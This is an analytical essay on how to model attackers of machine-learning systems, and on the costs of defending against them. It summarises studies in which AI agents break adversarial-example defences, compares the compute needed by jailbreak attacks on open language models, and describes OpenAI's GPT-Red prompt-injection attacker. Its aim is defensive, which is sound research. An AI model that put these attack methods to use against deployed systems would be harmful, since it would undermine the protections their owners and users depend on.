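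The researchers deliberately gave the attacker full knowledge of the model, reasoning that a network that resists such an attacker should do even better in practice. That reasoning fails here because they partly credit the result to gradient masking, which hinders only attacks that follow the gradient. They say realistic attackers don't use gradients, yet they tested only attacks that do. Their network may be a good choice for its speed and accuracy, but its robustness to the attackers they expect remains unknown.

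The two papers make a reasonable case that the owner of an internal detector needn't assume attackers have white-box access. They give weaker grounds for ignoring transfer attacks. Settling whether the owner can ignore those would require a test on detectors in use, like the one Wang and colleagues ran on cars.

### Why a lack of reports is weak evidence

Researchers who doubt that attackers use advanced methods often point out that nobody has documented a case. Investigators usually have to guess what a criminal knew from the altered input, whereas researchers running a field test know exactly what the attacker knew because they played the part themselves.

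Before an attack becomes a public case, someone has to notice that the system made a mistake, realise that the mistake was deliberate, work out how the attacker caused it and then publish the details. Suppose each of these steps happens 30% of the time. Only $0.3^4$, or 0.8%, of attacks would then become public. The probability that $n$ independent attacks all stay unreported, if each has a probability $r$ of becoming public, is

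$$(1-r)^n.$$

With $r = 0.008$, a hundred attacks would leave no public record about 45% of the time, and five hundred would leave none only about 2% of the time. Finding no record is therefore some evidence against very frequent attacks, but little evidence against dozens of them. The 30% is an invented figure, and the true one surely depends on the system. For example, someone will investigate the loss from a theft, but a malicious file that passes a filter may leave nothing to investigate.

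Some evidence suggests that the first two steps often fail. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) cites interviews in which 24% of practitioners had not heard of any of four common types of attack on machine learning, including evasion, even though almost two thirds rated security as important or very important. Grosse and colleagues asked their participants to estimate, on a scale up to 100, how likely they were to notice an attack. The answers clustered around 50 in a way that suggested guesswork, and the researchers discarded them.

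Public collections also depend on who chooses to contribute. According to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), the AI Incident Database relies on submissions from journalists, users and researchers. These people can see when a chatbot insults a customer, but they are unlikely to learn that someone has got past a bank's fraud detector, and the bank has little reason to tell them. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the database and found no adversarial examples, whereas an earlier survey of practitioners by Grosse's team found reports of evasion.

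### AI agents and the cost of expertise

An attacker with good access may still lack the skill to use it. Designing an adaptive attack has usually required an expert, which is one reason to expect few such attacks outside research. AI agents, language models that can write and run code over many steps, could change this.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, ICML 2025) tests how well agents can break published defences for image classifiers without human help. The agent receives the defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images to alter. It succeeds if the altered images cut the model's accuracy to less than half its clean accuracy.

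The March 2025 version of the paper describes two groups of defences. One consists of 24 exercises from a Google course, which teachers had rewritten to be short and easy to analyse. The other consists of 51 implementations from real research projects, with all their outdated software and missing instructions. The conference paper gives these results:

| Attacker | Exercises broken | Real defences broken |
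|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The first two models did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the real defences as the other, so the exercises alone would not have shown most of the difference between them.

In the earlier version, the best single model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, failed on 40 of the 51 real defences. In 29 of those cases it couldn't adapt the defence's code to the form it needed, so it never got as far as an attack. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in one old version of a programming library. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in ordinary programming, which language models have been getting better at, and less of it in the specialised knowledge that makes someone like Carlini hard to replace. But when the code ran,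 the agents never found a way round gradients that a defence had made useless.

The attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the cheapest and broke 13% of the real defences, so each successful break cost about $4. These figures exclude the work of building the agent, which Carlini and colleagues had to design for this task after general-purpose coding agents failed to break any defences.

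Human experts did much better on the defences they chose to study, with Tramèr and colleagues weakening all thirteen of theirs. The benchmark results may also overstate the agents' ability, because the models might have seen published attacks on some of the defences in training. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, since giving an agent the published attack didn't noticeably improve its results. They also warn that breaking a defence in the benchmark doesn't prove that the best version of that defence is weak.

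These scores date from 2025 and are probably too low for current models. Newer scores don't seem to be public, and the team's results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Other signs of progress are indirect. In *Claudini* (2026), agents developed algorithms for attacking language models, and these outperformed more than 30 existing ones, though the agents did worse without earlier methods to build on. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes Anthropic's Mythos Preview as a big jump in the ability to exploit weaknesses in code. Exploiting software is a different task from fooling a classifier, but both involve working through unfamiliar code, which is where the agents in the benchmark most often failed.

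### What cheap expertise changes

An owner who expects weak attackers may be counting on them to lack access, skill or motive. AI agents mostly reduce the skill an attacker needs. Every agent in *AutoAdvExBench* received the defence's source code, so the results don't show what an agent could do against a system it can't inspect. If a company keeps its weights private and returns no outputs, an attacker with an agent still has to start from a surrogate model.

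Anyone attacking an open-weight model, or a product that customers install, already has the access they need and may have been held back only by not knowing how to use it. A defence for such a model can no longer rely on how few people have the skills of attack researchers. This weakens the comparison with a bicycle lock, because most bicycle thieves can't buy expert help for a few dollars, as these attackers can.

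Easily available expertise can also make limited access more useful. An AI agent that knew as much about web pages as the winners of the phishing contest might let a less skilled person succeed with as few queries as they did, though *AutoAdvExBench* didn't test this.

The change matters least for attackers who could always afford skilled staff, such as the organised spammers Facebook described. For attackers with little money, the next method may now be cheaper. Konstantin Berlin of Sophos called building a tool that produces many varied attacks the expensive part. That is programming work, so it is likely to get cheaper as agents improve.

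Defenders can use the same agents. A company can give an agent its full source code, which outsiders often don't have, and let it attack a new defence before release. Each attempt costs a few dollars, so cost is no longer a good reason to skip an adaptive test. If the attack succeeds, the company has found a weakness to fix. If it fails, that is little evidence that the defence is secure, since the best agents in the 2025 tests failed to break most of the real defences, including some that people had already broken.

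## How attacker capability is graded

A threat model has to describe the attacker precisely enough to test against, whether the system's owner expects an expert with an AI agent or a spammer with one account. The terms "white-box" and "black-box" are too vague for this, so researchers and security evaluators have devised finer scales. Some rank what attackers know, and others measure how much effort an attack takes.

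### Ranking attackers by what they know

Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, treat every source an attacker can learn from as an oracle that answers queries. One oracle dominates another if the attacker could feasibly compute the second one's answers from the first one's. Seeing a model's scores dominates seeing only its labels, because the label is the class with the highest score. Having the weights dominates both, because anyone who has them can run the model.

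They sort this information into four categories:

| Category | What the attacker may have |
|---|---|
| Model | The weights, scores or labels; the exact architecture or a list of possible ones |
| Data | The training data, other data of the same kind, unrelated data, or any combination |
| Training | The exact training procedure, or facts about it such as the loss |
| Defence | The defence and its settings, the defence alone, or a list of possible defences |

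Some attackers can't be ranked against each other. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, one attacker knew the network's exact architecture but built the surrogate without the defence, while another knew the defence but had only a rough idea of the architecture.

An attacker with the weights doesn't always rank highest. As Fenaux and Kerschbaum classify those experiments, the attackers with the weights had no training data, whereas those who trained surrogates did, so strictly speaking neither group dominates the other. Yet the attackers with the weights did much more damage. The ranking is based on what one attacker could work out from another's information, so it doesn't measure how much damage either could do.

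The framework also handles query budgets poorly. It records how many queries an attacker has left, but its rule for when one attacker dominates another compares only what each query returns. An attacker who sees scores therefore ranks above one who sees only labels, even though an attacker with a million label queries may be more dangerous than one with ten score queries.

### What the ranking suggests about transfer attacks

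Fenaux and Kerschbaum used their categories to compare attacks from twenty papers, chosen from 83 published since 2022. On undefended ImageNet classifiers, the best transfer attack caused errors on 93.5% of images, while white-box attacks caused errors on 95.6% to 100%. An attack that used only labels reached 99.5%. They concluded that transfer attacks might be easier than researchers had thought.

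The transfer attackers in these papers still knew a lot. Most built their surrogates with the target's own training method, and the papers usually didn't list this as an assumption. On CIFAR-10, a transfer attack caused an error rate of 92.6% with the training data and 47.2% with only unrelated data, although the second figure comes from a single custom-built model. But knowing more about the data and training made little difference to an attacker who had the weights. How much a piece of information helps therefore depends on what else the attacker has, which a ranking can't show.

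The evidence on defended models is much weaker. The paper reports that a transfer attack caused an average error rate of 47.5% across five defended CIFAR-10 networks, while two white-box attacks averaged about 42%. But the five transfer results it lists average 42.5%, and, more importantly, the white-box attacks were tested on different networks. Four of the five networks in the transfer test used ensemble adversarial training, the 2017 defence that better transfer attacks had already beaten. On the fifth, an adversarially trained network by Mądry and colleagues, the transfer attack raised the error rate only from 12.9% to 21.6%. So the comparison doesn't show that transfer attacks match white-box attacks on well-defended models.

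### Counting computation instead of queries

A query budget is easy to state and enforce, but two attacks that make the same number of queries can differ greatly in cost. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, count the arithmetic operations that an attack on a language model needs. Running a model with $N$ parameters on a text of $L$ tokens, which are words or parts of words, takes about

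$$C \approx 2NL$$

operations, and computing a gradient takes about twice as many again. Adding up these costs puts attacks that use gradients and attacks that only send messages on the same scale.

They then plot an attack's success rate against the average computation it has used. If $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ is the share of harmful requests that succeed within $\lambda$ attempts, and $\bar{C}(\lambda)$ is the average computation used by then, the computation needed for a 50% success rate is

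$$C_{0.5} = \min_{\lambda}\bigl\{\bar{C}(\lambda) : \hat{R}(\lambda) \ge 0.5\bigr\}.$$

The experiments covered ten open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The gradient attack used the target's weights, the rewriting attack used a second language model to revise the request after each failure, and the template attack used stock wordings. Each attack had up to ten attempts at each of 200 harmful requests. The table gives the computation needed for 50% success, in trillions of operations, followed by the success rate after ten attempts.

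| Model | Gradient attack | Rewriting attack | Template attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, before instruction and safety training | 59 / 100% | 11 / 100% | 9 / 100% |
| Tulu 3, after the first stage of that training | not reached / 31% | not reached / 42% | 52 / 50% |
| Tulu 3, after the last stage | 504 / 54% | 72 / 79% | 26 / 90% |
| Qwen3-4B | not reached / 36% | 31 / 98% | 21 / 86% |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 189 / 67% | 45 / 75% | 25 / 83% |

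The first row shows why computation is worth counting. All three attacks eventually succeeded on every request, but the gradient attack needed more than six times as much computation as the template attack to reach 50% success. The middle rows, like the success rates, show that Tulu 3 resisted attack best after the first stage of training and became easier to attack later.

Ehghaghi and colleagues report one clear case where the ranking of two models changed with the attacker's budget. Under the rewriting attack, the ordinary Qwen3-4B held up better at small budgets, and the version with extra safety training did better at large ones. More often, the ranking depended on the type of attack. At every budget, extra safety training made the model slightly harder to beat with templates but easier to beat with gradients. A threat model therefore has to state which methods the attacker can use as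 well as the budget.

An average over many requests can also hide weak spots. For the model with extra safety training, the template attack needed about five times as much computation to reach 50% in harassment, the most resistant category, as in cybercrime, the least resistant. On a second set of requests, the difference between the most and least resistant categories was about threefold.

### What computation leaves out

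A larger model uses more computation to answer any question, so this measure counts more computation for an attack on it even if the model is no harder to fool. The formula also includes the computation used by the automatic judge, a model with 8 billion parameters that decides whether each attempt succeeded. When the target has only half a billion parameters, most of the computation counted for a template attack must come from the judge, though an attacker could read the answers instead of using one. In the tests, moving from the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to the 7-billion version multiplied the computation for the template attack by 2.8, but the attack's success rate after ten attempts fell only from 99% to 94%.

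What an attacker spends can also differ from the computation an attack uses. When someone attacks a hosted service, its owner runs the model and the attacker pays only for an account. An attacker can also do the heavy computation elsewhere. Ehghaghi and colleagues used a half-billion-parameter model to build gradient attacks, then sent them to a model with 8 billion parameters. The success rate was 15% on one set of requests and 6% on the other, and it levelled off well before the tenth attempt.

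The entries marked "not reached" mean only that an attack didn't reach 50% within ten attempts. None of the attacks was designed for the specific model it was used against. The measure also excludes the time people spend designing an attack, which Apruzzese and colleagues wanted cost-based threat models to count. Two attacks could use the same amount of computation even though one took an expert a month to develop and the other came from a public website.

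### The case for simpler targets

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, also include computational effort in their definition of an attacker's capability, alongside knowledge and limits on the changes allowed. Their main concern is that researchers can't learn much from tests that nobody can repeat or compare. For an input $x$, let $\delta^*(x)$ be the largest change in the model's output that an allowed attack could cause. Researchers can rarely calculate it, but they can try to trap it between two figures:

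$$\underline{\delta}(x) \;\le\; \delta^*(x) \;\le\; \overline{\delta}(x)$$

Any attack that someone has carried out gives a lower bound on how bad the worst case is, and a mathematical guarantee gives an upper bound. Both are hard to establish for language models. Guarantees don't scale well to models this large. Attacks are hard to score because people disagree about which answers are harmful, and researchers often have another language model decide, which may be unreliable.

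Schwinn and colleagues recommend that researchers test one type of harm at a time, on open models and with standard benchmarks. They note that some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it. A single overall score then mixes a model's resistance to attack with its developer's choices about what it should do. *Risk Under Pressure* partly follows this recommendation by reporting results by category, but its success rates still depend on one automatic judge.

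They also point out that a standard way to check an image attack is to confirm that it always succeeds with an unlimited perturbation budget, but that this check doesn't work for language models. In early 2025, even unrestricted attacks on language models often failed unless people put in a lot of work. Researchers therefore couldn't tell whether an attack failed because the model was strong or because the attack was weak, and the same doubt applies to the entries marked "not reached".

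A measure can be simple and repeatable but still irrelevant to a particular owner, as Gilmer and colleagues argued about small perturbation budgets for images. Schwinn and colleagues want simple tests to supplement broader ones by making progress visible on parts of the problem. Such tests are a good way to compare defences in research, but they don't measure how much effort an owner should expect from an attacker.

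### Points for time, expertise and equipment

Security evaluators rate that effort as a system's "attack potential". The idea is part of the Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. *Model the System from Adversary Viewpoint* (2014) describes attack potential as the least effort with which an attack can succeed. It separates several things that "strong attacker" runs together:

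- Elapsed time is how long the attacker needs to find a weakness, develop an attack and carry it out.
- Expertise is general skill with the methods and the type of product.
- Knowledge of the system means details of this particular target, such as an insider might have.
- The window of opportunity is the access to the target that the attack needs.

For attacks on machine learning models, it is useful to distinguish elapsed time, which is how long the whole attack takes, from the window of opportunity, which is how much access to the target it needs. Someone preparing a transfer attack may spend months working on a surrogate model and then need the target for only a few seconds. Query attacks need much more access to the target, even when they take less time overall.

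*Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) shows how evaluators turn such factors into a rating. It discusses a scheme for cars, which has its own example values:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, purpose-built 7, several purpose-built items 9 |

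Evaluators add up the points for each attack, including those for knowledge of the system and window of opportunity. The attack's feasibility is high if the total is 13 or less, medium if it is 14 to 19, low if it is 20 to 24, and very low if it is 25 or more.

The 2021 phishing contest can serve as a worked example, although nobody rated it at the time. If an expert needed three weeks and an ordinary computer to get fake pages past the detectors, and public information and open access to the detectors add no points, the total is $6 + 4 + 0 = 10$ and the attack is highly feasible. If the expert had needed five weeks, the total would be $6 + 17 + 0 = 23$ and the feasibility would fall two bands, to low. If an AI agent let a layman do the work in a week against the same detectors, the total would be only 1.

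*Automotive Hardware Attacks* found similar instability in its examples. It rated four attack steps under different assumptions about what experts knew at the time and the type of attacker. Three of the four changed rating, and one received all four possible ratings. Changes in expert knowledge alone could move the total by up to 16 points, more than the width of the "high" band. A rating is therefore hard to interpret without its date and a description of the assumed attacker, especially in a field where expertise is becoming easier to acquire.

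Adding up points also makes different obstacles look interchangeable. Six points for expertise count the same as six for access, even though an owner can limit access but can't stop people from learning. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) avoids part of this problem by recording separately, for each attack technique, whether an attacker needs none, some or all of each kind of access and knowledge, such as access to the model's predictions or knowledge of its training data. An owner can then see which attacks a particular restriction would rule out. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020) adds the question of whether an easier attack that avoids the model altogether, such as knocking over a stop sign, would achieve the same goal.

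Counting the hours that skilled people need to defeat a defence would avoid the jumps between bands and include the human work that a count of operations leaves out. But the result would depend heavily on who took part and what they already knew, and it would fall sharply once someone published a working method.

### The attacker OpenAI specified for GPT-Red

Some developers define their attacker by listing permissions instead of giving a score. OpenAI did this for GPT-Red, a model it trained to find prompt injections against its other models. According to Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, the threat model was meant to represent a realistic attacker. It gives GPT-Red the following access:

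- It can alter one response from a tool that the target uses, such as a single search result, or a set of ordinary files.
- It can't alter protected material, such as the file in which a user keeps standing instructions for the agent.
- It usually sees the user's latest message and the original text that it will replace.
- It can query the target a limited number of times, but doesn't have the weights.
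- After a query, it sometimes sees everything the target did in response, and often the probabilities the target gave to each token.

By the definition used here, this attacker is black-box but very well informed. Someone who plants a malicious instruction on a public web page normally doesn't know what a visitor has asked an agent to do and can't watch the agent's every step, so the assumption is pessimistic in these respects. It is more realistic if the attacker can open an account with the same product, guess a typical request and practise on their own page, though they still might not see the token probabilities.

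Real attackers may be able to change more than GPT-Red is allowed to. Someone who controls several pages that an agent visits, or who has gained access to a protected file, could mount attacks that this threat model rules out, and robustness to GPT-Red doesn't guarantee robustness to those attacks.

OpenAI also had to enforce these limits. Breaking the rules may be easier for an automated attacker than fooling the target, for example by changing something that no outsider could reach. Wallace and colleagues therefore usually put each attack in a fixed place, sometimes restricted its length or format, and used programs and language models to reject invalid attacks, which earned GPT-Red no reward. Without such checks, GPT-Red's success rate would include attacks that the threat model doesn't allow.

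### Inferring the attacker from the attack

All these methods start with an assumed attacker. Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026), in *SHERLOC*, work in the opposite direction, trying to infer an attacker's knowledge, capability and objective from the attacks they leave behind. They assume that the attacker chooses the best available change $\alpha$ to an input $x$:

$$\alpha^* = \arg\max_{\alpha \in \mathcal{A}_{\mathcal{C}}} \; g_{\mathcal{O}}(f_{\mathcal{K}},\, x,\, \alpha)$$

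Here $f_{\mathcal{K}}$ is the model the attacker believes they face, $\mathcal{A}_{\mathcal{C}}$ contains the changes they can make, and $g_{\mathcal{O}}$ measures how well a change serves their objective. The SHERLOC method searches for the knowledge, capability and objective that best reproduce the attacks.

Attackers with different knowledge and abilities can make the same change, so an investigator who sees only the change can't tell how much the attacker knew. Suppose a detector computes a weighted sum of two features, and an attacker raises the first by 0.4 and the second by 0.3. The attacker might know that the weights are 4 and 3, and be able to change both features equally easily. But an attacker who wrongly thinks the weights are equal, and finds the first feature easier to change, might do the same. If their limit is $3\alpha_1^2 + 4\alpha_2^2 \le 0.84$, the attack they think is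 best is also 0.4 and 0.3.

Choi and colleagues proved that this problem applies to linear models in general. If any two of the three characteristics are fixed, some version of the third will explain the attack. Collecting more attacks often doesn't help, because the best change to a linear model's input is the same for every input.

It helps somewhat with curved models, where the best change varies from one input to the next. In tests on artificial data with 12 features, SHERLOC recovered the attacker's capability and objective almost perfectly, but knowledge was much harder to recover. On a scale where 0 is no better than the initial guess and 1 is as good as knowing the truth, its score for knowledge was 0.46 to 0.48 after 100 attacks and 0.49 to 0.50 after 5,000.

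A defender may not need an accurate estimate of the attacker. Choi and colleagues trained models to resist the inferred attacker and compared them with models trained to resist the true one. When they inferred the attacker's knowledge, the defence gained between 89% and 100% of the possible improvement. In one test on handwritten digits, it gained at least 95% even though the estimate of the attacker's knowledge was almost useless. However, the possible improvement was small, at about 6.5 percentage points in the probability the model assigned to the correct answer.

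The method also needs the original version of each attacked input, which real investigators often lack. A spammer or phisher may write a message from scratch, so no original exists. The defender must know the general form of the attacker's problem in advance, and the tests covered only simple models. Even a large collection of phishing pages like those Apruzzese and colleagues studied might therefore not reveal whether the attackers had used gradients. The security company could still train its detector on the tricks it found.

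## Calculating which assumption to adopt

An owner can address part of the dispute between the three views by calculation, using estimates of how often attackers will strike, what successful attacks will cost, and how much accuracy each defence loses. Raff and colleagues combined these quantities in the formula behind their advice that most companies should use an ordinary model.

### The cost model

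Let $p$ be the share of all inputs that are attacks, $c_n$ the cost of an ordinary error and $c_a$ the cost of an error on an attacked input. The ordinary model has accuracy $A$, and the robust model gives up $z$ of it. The two models cost the same when

$$\underbrace{(1-p)(1-A)\,c_n + p\,c_a}_{\text{ordinary model}} = \underbrace{(1-p)(1-A+z)\,c_n + p\,(1-A+z)\,c_a}_{\text{robust model}}$$

Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that attacks on the robust model add no errors at all. If both kinds of error cost the same, the equation reduces to $z = Ap$. In their example, an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, so a robust model is worth having only if its accuracy is at least 94.05%. (The simplified formula they print for unequal costs is missing a factor of $z$, but this result is correct.)

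Robust training also adds a cost $D$ to each prediction, so it pays for itself only when an error costs more than $D/(Ap-z)$. Suppose 5% of inputs are attacks, the robust model loses 2 points of accuracy, and the extra training costs half a cent per prediction. Robust training then pays for itself only if an error costs more than about 18 cents. If $Ap$ is smaller than $z$, the robust model isn't worth using even if the extra training is free.

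### Break-even attack rates for two defences

No existing defence makes attacks harmless, so a more realistic version of the formula needs each model's accuracy under attack. Let $a_0$ and $r_0$ be the undefended model's accuracy on ordinary and attacked inputs, and $a_1$ and $r_1$ the defended model's. The defence costs $(1-p)(a_0-a_1)\,c_n$ per input in extra ordinary errors and saves $p\,(r_1-r_0)\,c_a$ in errors under attack. Setting these equal and writing $k$ for $c_a/c_n$ gives the break-even attack rate:

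$$p^* = \frac{a_0-a_1}{(a_0-a_1) + k\,(r_1-r_0)}$$

The ImageNet results for PubDef, the defence trained only against attacks from public models, provide the numbers. The undefended model got 80.4% of ordinary images and 0.0% of attacked ones right, the adversarially trained model 63.0% and 36.2%, and PubDef 78.6% and 63.0%. With equal costs, adversarial training breaks even at $17.4/(17.4+36.2)$, or 32.5%, and PubDef at $1.8/(1.8+63.0)$, or 2.8%. The thresholds fall quickly as errors under attack become more expensive:

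| Cost of an error under attack | Adversarial training beats no defence above | PubDef beats no defence above |
|---|---|---|
| Same as an ordinary error | 32.5% of inputs | 2.8% of inputs |
| 10 times as much | 4.6% | 0.28% |
| 100 times as much | 0.48% | 0.029% |

Raff and colleagues assume that attacks add no errors to the robust model. With that assumption, the first threshold for adversarial training would have been 21.6% instead of 32.5%. The assumption is therefore too favorable to robust models, although Raff and colleagues argue against using them.

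A company can't decide which assumption to adopt just by calling attacks rare, because rates that most companies would probably call low can still justify a defense. When a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary mistake, one attack in 200 inputs is enough to justify adversarial training, and one in 3,500 is enough to justify PubDef. Raff and colleagues, however, conclude that the risk of white-box evasion is roughly zero because they rate its probability as roughly zero.

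### When some attackers have the weights

These figures assume that every attacker uses public models. In that case, PubDef is the better choice at every attack rate, because it is more accurate than adversarial training on both ordinary and attacked images. But a white-box attacker reduces PubDef's accuracy to 0%. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) lists the adversarially trained model's accuracy as 35.0% under the standard set of white-box attacks and 34.4% under a stronger set.

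Suppose a share $w$ of attacks comes from white-box attackers and the rest from attackers with public models. The two defences do equally well under attack when

$$63.0\,(1-w) = 36.2\,(1-w) + 35.0\,w,$$

which gives $w = 26.8/61.8$, or about 43%. Below that share, PubDef is better however frequent or costly attacks are. Above it, adversarial training wins once attacks are costly enough to make up for its 15.6 points of lost clean accuracy. If half of the attacks are white-box and each success costs 100 ordinary errors, it wins when more than 3.7% of inputs are attacks. If three quarters are white-box, it wins above 0.8%.

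The 43% is probably too high for an owner who keeps the adversarially trained model private. Sitawarin and colleagues appear to have included that model among the 24 public models they used to build their attacks. If so, some of the "transfer" attacks on it used its own weights, which would explain why its 36.2% accuracy against them is so close to the white-box figure. The model got 57.6% right against an attacker with 1,000 queries. In tests by Djilani and colleagues, transfer attacks from ordinary surrogates changed fewer than 3% of the answers from what seems to be the same network. If keeping the model private raised its accuracy against transfer attacks to 50%, the 43% would fall to 27%, and at 60% accuracy it would fall to 8%.

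Query attacks also strengthen the case for adversarial training. After 1,000 queries, PubDef's accuracy on ImageNet was 32.3% and the undefended model's was 17.9%. If the remaining attackers use public models, adversarial training is more accurate under attack than PubDef once query attacks make up about 51% of all attacks. An owner who can reliably block long series of queries can ignore these attacks, but the calculation should then include the cost of blocking them.

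Fenaux and Kerschbaum found in their *SoK* that transfer attackers who know the training data and method can come close to white-box success, so the division into two kinds of attacker is rough. An attacker who trained a good copy of PubDef would leave the original with an accuracy between 0% and 63.0%, but nobody seems to have measured it.

The adversarially trained network in this example also dates from 2020. The most robust ImageNet model on RobustBench gets 78.8% of ordinary images right and 62.1% under white-box attack, about as good as PubDef's results against much weaker attackers. It is a far larger network, so the comparison isn't fair to PubDef, but a company with enough computing power may be choosing between the two. The best ordinary model gets 91.0% of ordinary images right. If attackers can always fool that model, the robust one breaks even when about 16% of images are attacked,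 assuming errors on attacked and ordinary images are equally bad. If errors on attacked images are 100 times as bad, it breaks even at 0.2%.

### Attackers who respond to the defence

The attack rate, treated as fixed so far, can depend on the defence. Attackers can give up when a defence makes attacks unprofitable and come back when the owner removes it. In *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021) treat the choice as a game in which the owner picks a model and the attacker decides whether to attack.

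If a success earns the attacker $R_+$, a failure costs $R_-$ and each attempt costs $O$, attacking pays when the chance of success is above

$$\mu = \frac{O + R_-}{R_+ + R_-}.$$

Suppose a success is worth $10, an attempt costs $1, and each failure also costs the attacker an account worth $8. Then $\mu$ is $9/18$, or 50%. An attacker with public models succeeds every time against the undefended ImageNet model, 63.8% of the time against the adversarially trained one, and 37.0% of the time against PubDef, so only PubDef makes the attack unprofitable.

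If the attacker can't tell which model is in use, neither side can settle on a fixed choice. The owner does better without PubDef when attacks are rare, but dropping it makes attacks profitable again. Once attacks become common, the owner does better with PubDef, and attackers leave. In equilibrium, each side varies its choice so that the other does equally well with either option. The owner uses the undefended model about 21% of the time, so that the average attack succeeds 50% of the time. The share of inputs attacked equals the owner's break-even rate, which is 2.8% if the two kinds of error are equally bad.

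That attack rate depends on the owner's losses, not the attacker's. If a heavier penalty for failure raised $\mu$ to 60%, attackers would still attack 2.8% of inputs, while the owner would use the undefended model about 37% of the time. An owner who commits permanently to PubDef and lets attackers see this does slightly better, because attackers then stay away and the owner loses only clean accuracy. Revealing the commitment helps because attackers can choose not to attack, unlike in the game by Fenaux and colleagues.

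An owner can't use the attack rate measured with a defence in place to decide whether to remove that defence, since the defence may be what keeps the rate low.

Samsinger and colleagues expect $\mu$ to be close to zero in practice, since few attackers face punishment and an attack costs little compared with its reward. Rational attackers would then attack whenever they could, and the important number would be the largest share of inputs they control. Samsinger and colleagues think this could be as low as 1%, in which case an owner might reasonably use no defence. But they assume that errors under attack cost no more than ordinary ones. At a cost ratio of 100, an attack rate of 1% is well above the break-even rate for both PubDef and adversarial training.

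The choice of defence also affects what share of attackers have the model's weights. Stealing the weights raises an attacker's success rate from 37% to 100% against PubDef, but only from 63.8% to 65.0% against the adversarially trained model, and not at all against an undefended model. PubDef therefore gives attackers much more reason to steal the weights, so the white-box share is likely to rise after an owner adopts it. An owner who assumes that 10% of attackers will have the weights because 10% do today may be underestimating the risk.

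Nobody knows an attacker's costs exactly. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022), which measures an attacker's limits in money, points out that a system robust to attackers with a given level of costs is also robust to attackers with higher costs. It is therefore safer to underestimate the costs than to overestimate them.

### Three rules for an uncertain owner

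An owner may not know which attackers to expect. Suppose there will be none, only attackers with public models, or only white-box attackers, and that if attackers come they account for 1% of inputs. A successful attack costs as much as 100 ordinary errors. The table gives the total cost per 100 inputs, counted in ordinary errors:

| Model | No attackers | Public-model attackers | White-box attackers | Largest regret |
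|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 19.6 | 119.4 | 119.4 | 61.2 |
| Adversarial training | 37.0 | 100.4 | 101.6 | 42.2 |
| PubDef | 21.4 | 58.2 | 121.2 | 19.6 |

An owner who wants to limit the worst case compares the highest loss in each row. Adversarial training has the smallest of these, at 101.6. This rule is closest to the view that designers should assume a fully informed attacker, but it doesn't always lead to a robust model. At the same attack rate, the undefended model would have the smallest worst-case loss if a successful attack were less harmful than about 49 ordinary errors.

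Regret is the extra cost of a choice compared with the best choice the owner could have made knowing which attackers would come. PubDef's regret is largest against white-box attackers, where it costs 121.2 and adversarial training costs 101.6, a difference of 19.6. The other two options each have a larger maximum regret, so an owner who minimises the largest regret chooses PubDef. The rule suits someone who wants protection against the most likely attacks without adding much cost if no attackers come, which is roughly the argument Sitawarin and colleagues make.

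The third rule is to minimise expected cost, which requires the owner to put a probability on each case:

| Chance of none / public-model / white-box attackers | No defence | Adversarial training | PubDef |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% / 1% / 1% | 21.6 | 38.3 | 22.8 |
| 90% / 8% / 2% | 29.6 | 43.4 | 26.3 |
| 10% / 20% / 70% | 109.4 | 94.9 | 98.6 |

Any of the three models can be the best choice, depending on the probabilities. This rule suits people who want to start from real attackers, and Raff and colleagues' formula is a version of it. Its weakness is that the probabilities come from the same poor evidence about attackers that caused much of the dispute.

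The choice by regret is sensitive to the figures used. If a successful attack did more harm than about 380 ordinary errors, adversarial training would have the smaller maximum regret. Its maximum regret would also be slightly smaller, 18.4 against 19.6, if the private model's accuracy against public-model attackers were 60% instead of 36.2%. An owner should try several plausible figures before relying on any of these rules.

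### What moves the answer

**Irreversible harm** makes errors under attack much worse than ordinary ones. Raff and colleagues give the example of a loan that a model approves by mistake. An ordinary borrower may return the money, or a court can order repayment, but a fraudster may already have moved it abroad. When the cost ratio is high enough, clean accuracy hardly matters, and the owner should choose whichever model does best under attack. But the adversarially trained model still fails on 65% of white-box attacks. If a single failure could kill someone or bankrupt the company, lowering the average cost isn't enough, and the owner needs a safeguard outside the model.

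With **published weights**, every attacker can be a white-box attacker. PubDef is then worse than no defence, because it loses 1.8 points of clean accuracy and gains nothing. Adversarial training breaks even at an attack rate of 33% if errors on attacked inputs are as harmful as errors on clean ones, and at 0.5% if they are 100 times as harmful.

**Fast patching** limits how long an attacker can reuse a working method. Suppose the cost ratio of 100 assumes 30 days of losses before the owner fixes the weakness. If the owner can fix it in one day and losses are proportional to time, the ratio falls to about 3.3. The break-even rates then rise from 0.48% to 12.6% for adversarial training and from 0.029% to 0.85% for PubDef. This assumes that the fix stops the method.

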